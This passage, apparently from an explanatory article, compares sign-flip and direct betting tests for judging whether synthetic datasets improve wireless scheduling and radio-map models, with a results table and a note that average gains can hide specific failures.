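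A more direct betting test asks whether the average δ is above zero, and doesn't need this assumption. It does need a known upper limit on the loss, and it can be much slower. The researchers compared the two on several tasks, including a scheduler for wireless data and a network that predicts radio signal strength across a map:

| Task | Method | Real tests used on average | Useful datasets accepted |
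|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Sign flips | 88 | 77.8% |
| Scheduling | Direct | 144 | 71.7% |
| Radio maps, squared error | Sign flips | 227 | 51.2% |
| Radio maps, squared error | Direct | nearly 400 | 3.3% |
| Radio maps, area of strong signal | Sign flips | 40 | 92.5% |
| Radio maps, area of strong signal | Direct | 40 | 95.7% |

The sign-flip method wrongly accepted fewer than 10% of the datasets that didn't help, though this wasn't guaranteed for harmful ones. Its advantage disappeared in the last comparison, where the loss had a natural limit and extreme differences were less common. An ordinary t-test with 40 maps did slightly better still, at 96.8%, but the tester has to choose the number of maps before seeing the result.

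Such a test is worth running because 101 of the 200 synthetic datasets in the scheduling task failed to improve the scheduler. The experiments measured average performance in every task, though, and a dataset can improve the average while a self-driving car still misses people lying on the road. A developer who wants to repair that failure would have to draw the real test cases from scenes like that, and check ordinary driving separately.
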